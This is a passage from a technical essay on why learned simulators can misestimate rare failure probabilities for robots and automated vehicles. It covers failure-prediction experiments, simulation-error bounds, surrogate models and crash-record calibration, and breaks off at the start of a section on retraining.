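The LIBERO-Goal results also show that a simulator can match the overall failure rate without distinguishing failures from successes. The comparison model gave a failing value to about 99 of the 484 failures and 371 of the 1,196 successes. It therefore predicted failure in 28.0% of all cases, close to the true rate of 28.8%, although its AUROC was no better than guessing. The repaired model was much better at distinguishing failures from successes but predicted failure in about 47% of cases, so it would rank below the comparison model in a test that compared only overall failure rates.

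Optimism can also fall because predictions become more pessimistic overall. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3%, lower than with the correct labels. But the average value for successful actions also dropped, to 0.147, and optimism on new failures was 57.9%, nearly twice as high as with the correct labels.

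The kind of failure in the training data mattered too. The researchers ran the released policy 8,000 times to collect 238 natural failures, then compared training on 140 of these with training on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations. Optimism fell to 46.9% with the altered demonstrations and to 66.9% with the natural failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that it helps to train on examples in which the same beginning leads to different outcomes, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

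Several results make the repair look less complete. Most of the test demonstrations had also been in the simulator's original training data, as successes. Three had not, and on the 53 failures built from those three, the comparison model's optimism was 28.3%, against 86% on the other 431. The repaired model's optimism on the same 53 was 11.3%. Perhaps the simulator reproduces the endings from its training data when a scene is familiar. Three demonstrations are too few to establish this, but the 80% figure may not hold for unfamiliar scenes.

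The generated images improved less than the values. On 231 of the test failures, optimism fell from 72.7% to 28.1% when measured by the value, but only from 55.8% to 45.0% when measured from the images. When the alteration was a tilted wrist, 82% of the predicted images still looked more like success than failure after the repair. Most testers judge failures from the video, so they would see much less of the benefit.

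The repair did not reliably extend to new kinds of failure. When Xu and colleagues left weak grips or early releases out of the added training data, optimism on the omitted kind still fell. When they left out tilted wrists, optimism on those failures fell slightly in one group but rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in another. The rare failures that testers most need to find may be of a kind that nobody has thought to add to the training data.

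One test of Ctrl-World used a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup, and checked whether the model's prediction was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. After training on successes alone, the model's predictions were closer to the recorded success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. After training that included verified failures, the number fell to 10. Three people who did not know which model had made each video judged the first 15 sequences. They saw no successes from the model trained with failures, although six of its predictions had counted as successes by the distance measure. Further tests with a cube did not establish that the improvement carries over from one object to another.

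### Storms missing from the training data

Weather researchers have tested whether a learned simulator can still produce a known kind of event after that kind is removed from its training data, which none of these robot experiments did. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. The model only makes forecasts, so the study involves no policy that chooses actions. They trained one version on the full historical record and another on the record without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, then used both to forecast recent Category 5 storms.

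The weather model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately, even though its training data contained many weaker ones. It forecast global weather about as accurately as the version trained with strong cyclones, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the gap. Similarly, the driving simulator Vista could not show a convincing collision until Seo and colleagues added collision footage to its training data.

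Other versions of the model, for which the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, did better. They still had some skill at forecasting strong cyclones in that basin, presumably because they had learned from storms elsewhere. By analogy, the crossing robot's simulator might be able to simulate a reversing van at one crossing if its data included reversing vehicles at others, but this would be much less likely if no vehicle in its data ever reversed.

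### From percentages to one in a million

All the robot tests concern common failures. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would have a 5% chance of appearing at all in WorldFailBench's 5,000 RoboTwin reference runs. The boundary test is even less sensitive, with ten runs per condition. If low sun made the crossing robot a hundred times as likely to collide, raising the probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, ten runs with the sun and ten without would still have a 99% chance of producing no collisions. The test would never select this pair of conditions.

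The labels are also too inaccurate for estimating rare failures. In WorldFailBench, two AI models judged whether each run had succeeded, and an expert settled their disagreements. People checked a sample of the cases where the models agreed and confirmed 97% of the labels. That is accurate enough to estimate a failure rate of 30%, but at a rate of 10⁻⁵, nearly every recorded failure could be a labelling mistake.

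These results therefore bear on rarer failures only by extrapolation, and even the direction of the error is uncertain. Let m be the share of real failures that a simulator turns into successes, and a the share of real successes that it turns into failures. Then

p_θ = (1 − m)p + a(1 − p).

In the crossing robot's simulator, m is about 66% and a is zero, so the robot looks safer than it is. If the simulator also showed a collision in one of every 10,000 safe crossings, p_θ would rise to about 10⁻⁴, ten times the true probability. The published tests measure both kinds of error in whole percentages, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would appear as zero in any of them.

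## The circularity argument, premise by premise

The crossing robot's engineers turned to simulation because they did not know how often the robot collides. To trust the simulated answer, they have to know that the simulator treats the transitions behind those collisions correctly, which is much the same knowledge they were missing. This circularity argument has four premises:

1. Simulated rollouts are evidence only about p_θ, the failure probability inside the simulator.
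2. The transitions that determine the true failure probability, p, are scarce or absent in the training data.
3. The training loss and ordinary validation barely register errors in those transitions.
4. Search and importance sampling concentrate on exactly those transitions.

The conclusion is that a narrow confidence interval around the estimate p̂ is no evidence that p̂ is close to p. This follows from premise 1 alone, because the interval's width depends only on simulated rollouts. The rest of the argument is about why engineers can't simply assume that p_θ is close to p. They may still have good reasons to trust an estimate, but they need evidence other than the interval.

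### Evidence about the simulator

After training, the simulator's weights are fixed. Every rollout depends only on those weights, the policy and random numbers, so running more rollouts adds no new information about real roads. Two worlds that produce the same training log therefore lead to the same simulator and the same estimates, even if the robot is much safer in one of them.

Suppose the reversing van of route B hits the robot in two crossings per million and, for simplicity, that it always hits the robot when it appears. A log of 100,000 crossings then contains no such van with probability (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.82. In that case, the engineers cannot tell from the log or from a simulator trained on it whether such vans exist. If a test uses only the log and the simulator, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there are none, it can detect the vans at most 22% of the time when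 they do exist (0.82 × 5% + 18%), even with a billion more rollouts.

Engineers can reply that they rarely need p itself. Often they want to know whether a new version of the policy is safer than the old one, and a bias that affects both versions equally would not change the answer. Write b for the ratio p_θ/p, which is about 0.34 for the crossing robot. Then

p_θ(new)/p_θ(old) = [b(new)/b(old)] × [p(new)/p(old)].

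The simulated comparison is exact if b is the same for both versions. It still ranks them correctly if the two values of b differ by a smaller factor than the true failure probabilities do.

Suppose an update halves the chance that the robot's brakes respond late. The true collision probability falls by 40%, from 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the simulator shows a 50% reduction, which is close enough for most decisions. Suppose instead that an update makes the robot pause in the road when it is unsure, which cuts route A collisions by a quarter but triples route B collisions. The true probability rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the simulator shows a 25% reduction.

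*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents an error bound that gives a reason to expect b to vary. The bound has one term for the model's error and another for how far the tested policy departs from the policy that collected the data. The assumption that two versions share a bias is therefore most plausible when the new version behaves much like the old one, and least plausible when the update changes which kinds of failure are likely.

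### New combinations of common parts

On average, 100,000 real crossings contain 0.8 collisions by route A and 0.2 by route B, so a log of that size typically has one collision or none. This supports premise 2, but a collision can be rare even when each of the events that cause it is common. Each of the three faults on route A occurs about 2,000 times in such a log. If the engineers know that the faults are independent, they can estimate each fault's rate with a relative standard error of about 2.2% and multiply the three rates to estimate the probability of a route A collision. That estimate has a relative standard error of about 3.8%, and they can make it even if the log contains no collisions.

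This is the best objection to premise 2, and it shows that the number of recorded failures does not by itself limit what a simulator can learn. It holds only if the simulator gets the rate of each part right, because multiplying the rates also multiplies their errors. The crossing robot's simulator underestimates each fault rate by a quarter, which lowers its estimate of route A's probability by 58%. If a failure needed ten such faults, the same error in each would lower the estimate by 94%.

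The simulator also has to get the dependence between the parts right. Suppose that, unlike in the example so far, the sun is low in 5% of crossings, and that in those crossings the camera misses the car 20% of the time and the driver fails to slow down 20% of the time. In the other crossings, each fault has a probability of about 1.05%, so its overall rate is still 2%. The two faults now coincide in 0.21% of crossings instead of 0.04%, which makes route A about five times as likely.

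Testers could catch this error, because the log would contain about 210 cases of the two faults occurring together, when only 40 would be expected if the faults were independent. They could not check in the same way whether all three faults occur together more often than the pairs suggest, because the log has too few such cases.

Finally, the simulator has to produce the right outcome when the parts interact. The driving simulator Vista was trained on many examples of cars and roads, yet it made another car disappear instead of crash. The objection does not apply to Route B if no part of the van's movement appears in the log.

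### Rare events from other people's videos

Broad pre-training could supply what the log lacks, as Waymo claims for its simulator built on Genie 3. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, and a broken-down truck blocking the road and facing the wrong way. Engineers can describe such scenes in words to generate them, or change the route of a recorded drive to see what would have happened. The Decoder notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

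Whether this answers premise 2 depends on what the engineers want. To find a failure, they need the event to occur in the videos and the simulator to reproduce it correctly for their own vehicle. The simulator must show how other road users would respond to the vehicle and what its lidar would record, although the original videos contain no lidar data. Waymo says simulations made from real dashcam footage have "the highest degree of realism and factuality", so scenes invented from a prompt are presumably less realistic and less factual.

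Estimating a probability also requires the event's frequency, and video collections are a poor guide to that. People film and share an elephant on the road because it is unusual. It helps to split the probability of a route B collision into two factors:

P(collision with van) = P(van reverses) × P(collision | van reverses).

A prompted simulator might supply the second factor, how often the robot fails to avoid such a van, but the first, how often such a van appears, has to come from records of real traffic. The training log contains no such van, so the rule of three bounds the first factor at 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the simulator correctly showed that the robot avoids nine such vans out of ten, the bound on route B would drop to 3 × 10⁻⁶. That tenfold reduction depends on the simulator being right about an event that the engineers have never recorded.

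### The accuracy that a guarantee requires

If the simulator were accurate enough at every step, p_θ would have to be close to p, however rare the failure. The usual measure of this accuracy is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let ε be the largest value of this distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one, over all the states the policy could reach.

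Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap between the simulated and real distributions. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε)^T is left after T steps. If a rollout stays in a failure state once it has failed, then

|p_θ − p| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

With an error of 1% per step over 100 steps, the simulated probability of an event could be off by up to 63 percentage points. Suppose the crossing robot's engineers want the simulated probability to be off by at most half of p, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. For a 100-step crossing, the bound guarantees this only when ε ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸.

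Checking a simulator to that precision is impractical. Suppose its only flaw is that it omits a transition that occurs in reality with probability ε at each step, and that testers would recognise this transition immediately. By the rule of three, they would need 60 million recorded steps without the transition to show that ε is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. That is 600,000 crossings, the same number they would need to show without a simulator that the robot collides in fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁶ of crossings.

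Lobel and Parr show that this worst-case bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. They compare two worlds that differ only in whether a system can leave the good state. In the first it stays there forever, and in the second it moves to the bad state with probability ε at each step. If the bad state is a collision, the two worlds' failure probabilities after T steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

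Most errors are less harmful. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static has a very large total variation error but can still predict perfectly how well every policy does. So a large ε does not show that p_θ is wrong. But testers who want to rely on such a simulator have to show that its errors are harmless for the failure in question.

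### What the training loss registers

To train a simulator that outputs probabilities, engineers usually minimise its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. As Dann and colleagues note, the expected loss is the sum of the world's randomness, which no simulator can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the simulated one. Only the divergence measures the simulator's error, and the loss alone doesn't show how much of the total is divergence.

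Suppose the crossing robot's simulator gives route B a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of the true 2 × 10⁻⁶. It is then wrong by a factor of two million. The extra expected loss per crossing, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, is

2 × 10⁻⁶ × ln(2 × 10⁶) − 2 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

This tiny penalty is an average over logs with and without the van. One van in a log lowers the wrong simulator's score by 14.5 nats. But 82% of logs contain no van, and on those the wrong simulator scores 0.2 nats better over the whole log than one with the correct probability, so training on most logs reinforces the error.

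Understating all three faults on route A by a quarter adds about 0.0023 nats per crossing to the loss, some 85 times as much. That increase is still easy to overlook in a video simulator, whose loss sums errors over every pixel of every frame. Ordinary validation has the same weakness. Training the weather model without strong cyclones left its general forecasts about as good as before.

Near misses are the strongest reply to premise 3. A real log of 100,000 crossings contains about 118 with exactly two of the three faults, each one fault short of a collision. The same number of simulated crossings contains about 66. The gap is nearly five standard errors, so testers who count near misses would notice the simulator's error on route A, which the overall loss hides, even if the log contained no collisions. Counting each fault separately would show the error even more clearly, since each occurs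 2,000 times in the log and 1,500 times in simulation.

Extrapolating from near misses works only if they arise in the same way as the failures. Counting two-fault crossings gives no information about the van. Even along a single route, the step from near miss to collision may follow a different rule from the steps before it. Extrapolating from the number of close passes overstates the risk if drivers who come within half a metre of the robot usually notice it and swerve, and understates it if the robot sometimes freezes in the road when its sensors detect a very close object.

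### An accurate surrogate with the wrong failure probability

Structural reliability engineers faced a version of this problem long before learned simulators. They often replace a slow computer model with a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of the model's runs. The model computes a margin g from random inputs Z, and a negative margin means failure. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, showed that the failure probability estimated from a surrogate can be badly wrong "no matter how accurate the surrogate model is".

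In the simplest example, the true margin is zero for every input, so the system never fails. The surrogate predicts a margin of −1/N. Its error shrinks towards zero at every input as N grows, but the failure probability computed from it is 1 for every finite N.

In Li and Xiu's next, less artificial example, Z is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The margin is −1 when Z is negative and 0 when Z is positive, so the true failure probability is 0.5. The surrogate is a sum of smooth polynomials, which can't reproduce the jump and oscillates around the correct values. The oscillations don't affect the failure count when Z is negative. When Z is positive, they push the surrogate's margin below zero about half the time, which adds about 0.25 to the failure probability. Adding polynomials shrinks the surrogate's average error, but its estimate of the failure probability stays near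 0.75.

Both examples put a large share of the outcomes exactly on the boundary between success and failure. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, study a more favourable case. If the surrogate's margin is never wrong by more than δ, only outcomes within δ of the boundary can change sides. For normally distributed inputs and a convex failure set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), they prove that the error in the failure probability is at most proportional to δ times a standard approximation of that probability, so the absolute error shrinks as the failure becomes rarer.

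The relative error can still be large. Suppose the robot fails when a standard normal quantity exceeds 4.265, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵. A simulator that makes this quantity a tenth of a standard deviation too low underestimates the failure probability by 36%, and an error of half a standard deviation makes the estimate more than ten times too small. For a failure with a true probability of 30%, the smaller error would give an estimate of 26.6%, which a typical validation test would not distinguish from the true value.

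Wagner and colleagues also need a limit on the error that holds for every input. They study numerical solutions of differential equations, where the error shrinks at a known rate as the grid gets finer. Training a neural network gives no such limit, and validation measures only an average error over the recorded data.

Li and Xiu's remedy, a hybrid of surrogate and original model, shows how little a small average error guarantees. They use the surrogate when its predicted margin is far from zero and run the original model when the margin is close to zero. According to their theorem, to keep the error in the failure probability below 5 × 10⁻⁶, "close" has to mean within about 447 times the surrogate's root-mean-square error. If a simulator predicted the crossing robot's smallest distance to a car with a root-mean-square error of five centimetres, testers would have to repeat in reality every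 crossing with a predicted distance under 22 metres.

The remedy works well when the original model is another computer program. In one test with a failure probability of 0.35%, Li and Xiu increased the number of original runs until the estimate stopped changing. With a good surrogate, 300 runs were enough to reproduce the result of a million. In *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs further by fitting additional surrogates near the boundary, but they still need original runs there. They warn that a surrogate fitted to too few or badly distributed samples can give a biased failure probability. A robot's training log is badly distributed in this sense, because nearly all its crossings are far from a collision.

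### Where search and sampling look

With the proposal that raises the probability of each fault on route A to 0.5, a study of 70,000 rollouts contains about 8,750 crossings with all three faults. The training log contains 0.8 such crossings on average. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how the simulator handles a situation that appears in its training data once or not at all.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, give the mathematical reason why errors matter most in these rollouts. They ask by what percentage a rare event's probability changes when a model parameter θ changes slightly. If A is the event and p_θ(x) is the probability of a run x, the answer is

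d log P_θ(A)/dθ = E[d log p_θ(x)/dθ | x ∈ A],

an average taken only over the runs in which the event occurs. With A as the failure set, those runs follow the ideal proposal of importance sampling. Raising one fault's rate by 1% of its value makes every route A collision 1% more likely, so route A's probability rises by 1%. Over all crossings, the same derivative averages zero.

The Cramér–Rao inequality, a classical result, gives a limit on this sensitivity that can be estimated from ordinary runs, for which there are plenty of data. But the limit grows as 1/√p. For the 1% change in one fault's rate, it would allow route A's probability to change by about 50%. Dupuis and colleagues call this bound "rather useless" for rare events.

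A policy that behaves differently from the one in the log can also take the simulator beyond its data, even when nothing unusual happens on the road. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a theorem about this counterfactual error, the error for actions other than the logged ones. The idea is easiest to see with a single number a for the action. Let μ(z) be the average action of the logged policy in state z, and suppose the simulator's prediction contains the error

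D × (a − μ(z)).

If the logged actions scatter around μ(z) with standard deviation σ, the mean squared error on the log is δ = D²σ². For actions that scatter with standard deviation 1, the error is D² = δ/σ², which is 100 times larger than on the log if σ = 0.1 and 10,000 times larger if σ = 0.01. If the logged policy always takes the same action in the same state, σ is zero and D cannot be estimated from the log.

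If the robot in the log always stopped when a car came within ten metres, the log doesn't contain the data to separate the effect of stopping from the effect of a car being near. The simulator may therefore be badly wrong about a new policy that keeps moving. An adversary that makes the approaching driver act in ways real drivers seldom do could expose similar errors.

The theorem shows that such amplification is possible, but not that it occurs in every trained simulator. It assumes that the hidden state follows linear dynamics with normally distributed noise, and it concerns average prediction error, not failure probability. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with four kinds of nonlinear observation. When the logged actions hardly varied for a given state, the simulators predicted the effects of those actions well and the effects of other actions badly, and planners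 that used these simulators ended up further from their goals.

Optimisation makes the problem worse because it selects for the simulator's errors. This happened with the world-model planners, whose real success rate fell when they searched further. According to Dann and colleagues, a simulator can predict 99% of transitions correctly but get a single crucial one wrong, which an optimiser then learns to visit repeatedly.

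They also exploit this concentration by training the simulator in a game against an adversary that looks for policies whose simulated and real results differ most, then using those policies to decide where to collect more data. In control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Premise 4 becomes a strength in this way only if testers can collect real transitions from the places where the search leads. That is possible when the adversary finds an unusual way to steer a robot, but hard when the important event is a van that appears twice in a million crossings and that the simulator never generates.

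### Failures found and failures not found

A collision found in simulation is a specific prediction that this policy, from this starting position and with these disturbances, will collide. Engineers can replay it in a simulator they trust more, look for similar events in real records, or stage it on a closed road with a dummy car. If the real robot collides too, the fault is real, however poor the simulator is. If it doesn't, they have lost some time. But staging the collision can't establish how often it would happen on its own.

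When a search finds nothing, there is no event to check, and better searching helps only if the simulator can produce the failure.

Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that their robot has a dangerous weakness to unusual vehicle movements. If they are certain that the simulator can produce the relevant movement, and the search would then find the weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a weakness to 9%. But if there is only a 30% chance that the simulator can produce the movement, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 42%, and even a perfect search would lower it only to 41%. The engineers also have to get the 30% estimate from outside the simulator, because no number of rollouts can show which real events it leaves out.

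## Calibrating a simulator to outside records of rare events

Crash statistics cover far more driving than any training log, so engineers can learn ordinary behaviour from recorded drives and set the frequency of crashes from the statistics. A group at the University of Michigan has developed this approach over several years. Its paper *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the recorded rate for human drivers in Michigan at 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, or one every 333,000 miles. At that rate, a log of 100,000 miles would probably contain no crash.

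### Choosing which conflicts become crashes

An early version, *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023), used a neural network for ordinary driving in a simulation of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. A naturalistic driving environment is simulated traffic whose speeds, distances and crashes statistically match those of real traffic. Roadside sensors recorded the vehicles' positions 2.5 times per second, and the researchers also had videos and police reports of crashes.

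The network imitates drivers by predicting the next actions of all the vehicles together. Its training data came overwhelmingly from normal driving, so it predicted poorly in dangerous situations and on its own would have produced far too many crashes. The crossing robot's simulator produces too few.

Yan and colleagues added two components to correct the crash rate. A conflict critic checks the predicted movements for potential collisions and accepts each one with a probability that depends on the vehicles' trajectories. Otherwise, a second network, trained on physics and driving rules, changes the movements to prevent the collision. The researchers set the acceptance probabilities so that the simulated crashes matched real ones in rate and type.

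Suppose the first network produces a conflict in one of every 1,000 trips through a roundabout, and records show a crash in one of every 100,000. Accepting 1% of the conflicts gives the right crash rate, even if the conflicts look nothing like real ones. Matching the crash rate is therefore less informative than the good matches Yan and colleagues also report for crash severity and for near misses, measured by how soon one vehicle enters a space that another has just left.

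The Michigan group combined such traffic with importance sampling to test policies faster. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) tested two driving policies on a simulated highway where other vehicles made dangerous manoeuvres more often than in reality. It reports the same accuracy as ordinary sampling, several orders of magnitude faster. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose such manoeuvres, training on only the safety-critical moments of each drive.

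### Adding human error to ordinary driving

The group's current method, the behavioural safety assessment, makes simulated drivers crash by giving them lapses of attention. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Ordinary driving comes from two conventional models, a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead, fitted to recordings of real traffic, and a standard model of lane changes. Neither produces realistic crashes, because both describe crash-free driving. Using these conventional models makes the simulator less of a learned one than the 2023 network, but engineers could calibrate a learned simulator in the same way.

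In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the errors arise because every simulated vehicle has a small probability, at each time step, of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Depending on where this happens, it may cause a dangerous cut-in, a failed left turn or a conflict at a roundabout.

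The paper cites research that attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor control of the vehicle and 7% to sleepiness. Ignoring a neighbouring vehicle is a recognition error. If it is the only error in the simulator, it also has to represent the other errors, even though they may lead to different crashes. For example, a driver who misjudges a gap has seen the other car and may still brake.

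The next step is to tune the error probabilities to crash records. For each crash type k, the predicted rate is

R̂_k = Σ_i A_{k,i} I_i,

where A_{k,i} is the contribution of error i to the rate of crash type k, and I_i is the factor by which the testers multiply that error's probability. They choose the factors that minimise the total absolute difference between the predicted and recorded rates, keeping each factor between 0.5 and 2. They then run the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the procedure.

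Suppose that ignoring the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end and 0.2 side-on crashes per million miles, and that ignoring a red light causes 0.5 side-on crashes per million miles. If the records show 1.5 rear-end and 1.0 side-on crashes per million miles, scaling the first error by 1.5 and the second by 1.4 matches both rates exactly.

### When a collision needs several errors

The formula assumes that the crash rate is proportional to the probability of the error that causes the crashes. Liu and colleagues call this assumption "simplifying but necessary" and acknowledge that it holds only locally, so they repeat the fit. The assumption is reasonable when a single error is enough to cause a crash.

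A collision by route A takes three faults, so raising the probability of each by a third multiplies the collision rate by (4/3)³ ≈ 2.4. Repeating the fit does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the robot's engineers knew the true rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ from outside records and applied the Michigan procedure, starting each round from the latest simulated rate:

| Round | Probability of each fault | Simulated rate of route A | Factor needed by the formula | Factor after the limits |
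|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 | 2 |

The simulated rate would swing forever between less than half the true value and more than three times that value. If the engineers made only a third of each change given by the formula, the fault probability would go from 0.015 to 0.0219, 0.0202 and then 0.0200. But they would need to know that the collision takes three faults to choose that step. The Michigan simulator evidently did settle, presumably because one driver's inattention was enough to cause most of its crashes.

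A simulator can also match the total collision rate while leaving out one kind of collision. Suppose the engineers know only that the robot's overall collision rate is 10⁻⁵. Raising each fault probability to about 0.0215 makes route A alone produce that rate, so p_θ equals p for the current policy. But the calibrated simulator would show a 25% improvement for the update that makes the robot pause in the road, because it leaves out the route B collisions that the update adds.

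Records divided by crash type would reveal the gap, because they would show collisions with reversing vehicles at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the simulator produces none. Tuning the errors could not remove this mismatch, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. The engineers would then know that they had to add reversing vehicles to the simulator.

### Checking the calibrated traffic

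After calibration, simulated human traffic at Mcity, the university's test site, had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, 2.3% below the recorded rate. Liu and colleagues also compared the mix of crash types and locations with records from Ann Arbor and found a close match. They take these results to confirm the simulator's fidelity.

The 2025 paper reports using the same Michigan records from 2016 to 2021 to set the error probabilities and to check the crash rate, so the results mainly confirm that the tuning worked. A more demanding test would be to tune the simulator to records from some years or cities and check its crash rate against records from others.

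The target rate may not suit the simulated roads either. It is a figure for all of Michigan, while the Mcity site has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts in a small area, where real traffic might well crash more often per mile. Crash records also miss many minor collisions because nobody reports them.

### Estimating a vehicle's crash rate

The researchers then put Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, into the calibrated traffic. At each step, the accelerated test scores each possible manoeuvre of the surrounding vehicles by multiplying the probability that the driver makes it by the probability that it then causes a crash. Only the vehicle whose manoeuvres have the highest total score departs from its normal behaviour.

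In the 2025 version, the test multiplies the probability of a predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. An error with a natural probability of 10⁻⁵ at an intersection would occur 3% of the time, and its importance weight would be 1/3,000.

The test predicts which manoeuvres will cause a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested vehicle. If the vehicle fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, the test does not make that situation more common, so the sample may miss the failure.

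In about 3,500 laps of the route, which took 936 hours of computing time, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate. Crashes this common hardly require an accelerated test, since 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce a hundred of them. Acceleration would matter much more for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, which would have a hundred crashes in 33 million miles.

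The estimate leaves out some failures. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects, so perception errors could not cause a crash. With the same shortcut, the crossing robot's camera could never miss a car, and route A would disappear. The 2025 paper also excluded laps on which the vehicle got stuck, although one fault found in the test made Autoware stop in a roundabout, where a stopped car could cause a crash. The developers have since fixed that fault.

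It is also unclear which version of the system the estimate describes. The 2026 paper repeats the 2025 crash rate unchanged but reports different results on a separate test of 14 driving skills. Autoware passed six of them in both years, but not the same six. In 2025 it failed on handling a car cutting in and passed on merging into a roundabout, and in 2026 these results were reversed.

### Using real crash types as a prior

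Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, use crash records to decide what kinds of crash to generate, without fitting a rate per mile. Their system, CrashSim, starts from 20-second scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives an overhead picture and a description of the scene, along with US government statistics on how common each type of crash is. It picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly endanger the tested car.
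2. CrashSim retrieves a similar event from a small library of reconstructed real crashes and near-crashes.
3. A diffusion model generates the movements of the surrounding vehicles, using the retrieved event as a guide for the dangerous one.

About 9% of CrashSim's crashes would have to change category to match the real distribution over five broad categories (a total variation distance of 0.093). Without the vision-language model, the distance was 0.281. Removing the model also removed its analysis of the scene, so this comparison does not show how much the crash statistics helped. Lane-change crashes were still too common, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the many cars in adjacent lanes in the original scenes.

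The retrieved events made the drivers' reactions more realistic. In real crashes, braking and other emergency responses took up 32% of the sequence leading to the collision. The share was 22% in CrashSim and 12% without the library.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. Five driving policies differed much more on this set than on ordinary scenes. But the share of scenarios in which a policy crashes is not a crash rate per mile. Suppose the set represented human crashes perfectly and a policy avoided 60% of them. Human drivers have 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, so 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ would remain. The policy could also have any number of crashes in situations that human drivers handle safely, and a set built from human crashes would not contain those situations.

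CrashSim also generates each scenario around the tested car's recorded path, so if a policy drives differently, the other vehicles may not react to it as real drivers would. The researchers list more reactive traffic as future work.

### What human crash records can say about a new policy

A new policy may fail in ways that no human driver does, and human crash records would then be a poor guide to its risk. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. In their own test, Autoware sometimes stopped in the middle of an intersection to give way to a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. Records of human crashes cannot show how often such stops happen.

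Outside records still constrain estimates of how other road users behave. Autoware also failed to slow down for cars about to enter a roundabout without yielding. The resulting crash rate depends on how often drivers fail to yield, which the records help estimate, and on how Autoware responds, which the simulation tests directly. The case for calibration is therefore strongest for collisions that begin with another road user's mistake.

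For the crossing robot, good traffic records could correct the probability that a driver fails to slow down, from 0.015 to 0.02, and supply the missing vans. The camera and brake faults belong to the robot, so they would stay at 0.015. The simulated failure probability would become

0.015² × 0.02 + 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 6.5 × 10⁻⁶,

and the model error would fall from about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. To remove the rest, the engineers would have to measure how often the robot's own camera and brakes fail.

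This correction requires records of how often the dangerous event occurs, because crash reports count only the events that people failed to avoid. If pedestrians step out of the way of nine reversing vans in ten and the robot never does, reports of pedestrian accidents would understate the robot's risk from vans by a factor of ten. The engineers would need to count how often vans reverse over the crossing, for instance with a roadside camera. Drivers may also behave differently towards a robot than towards a person, and that difference cannot be measured from old records.

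### Retraining on the simulator's own errors

Developers can also search for situations that the simulator predicts wrongly and train it on them, as PROWL (2026) does. Xu and colleagues similarly trained on verified failures, but they chose the failures themselves.

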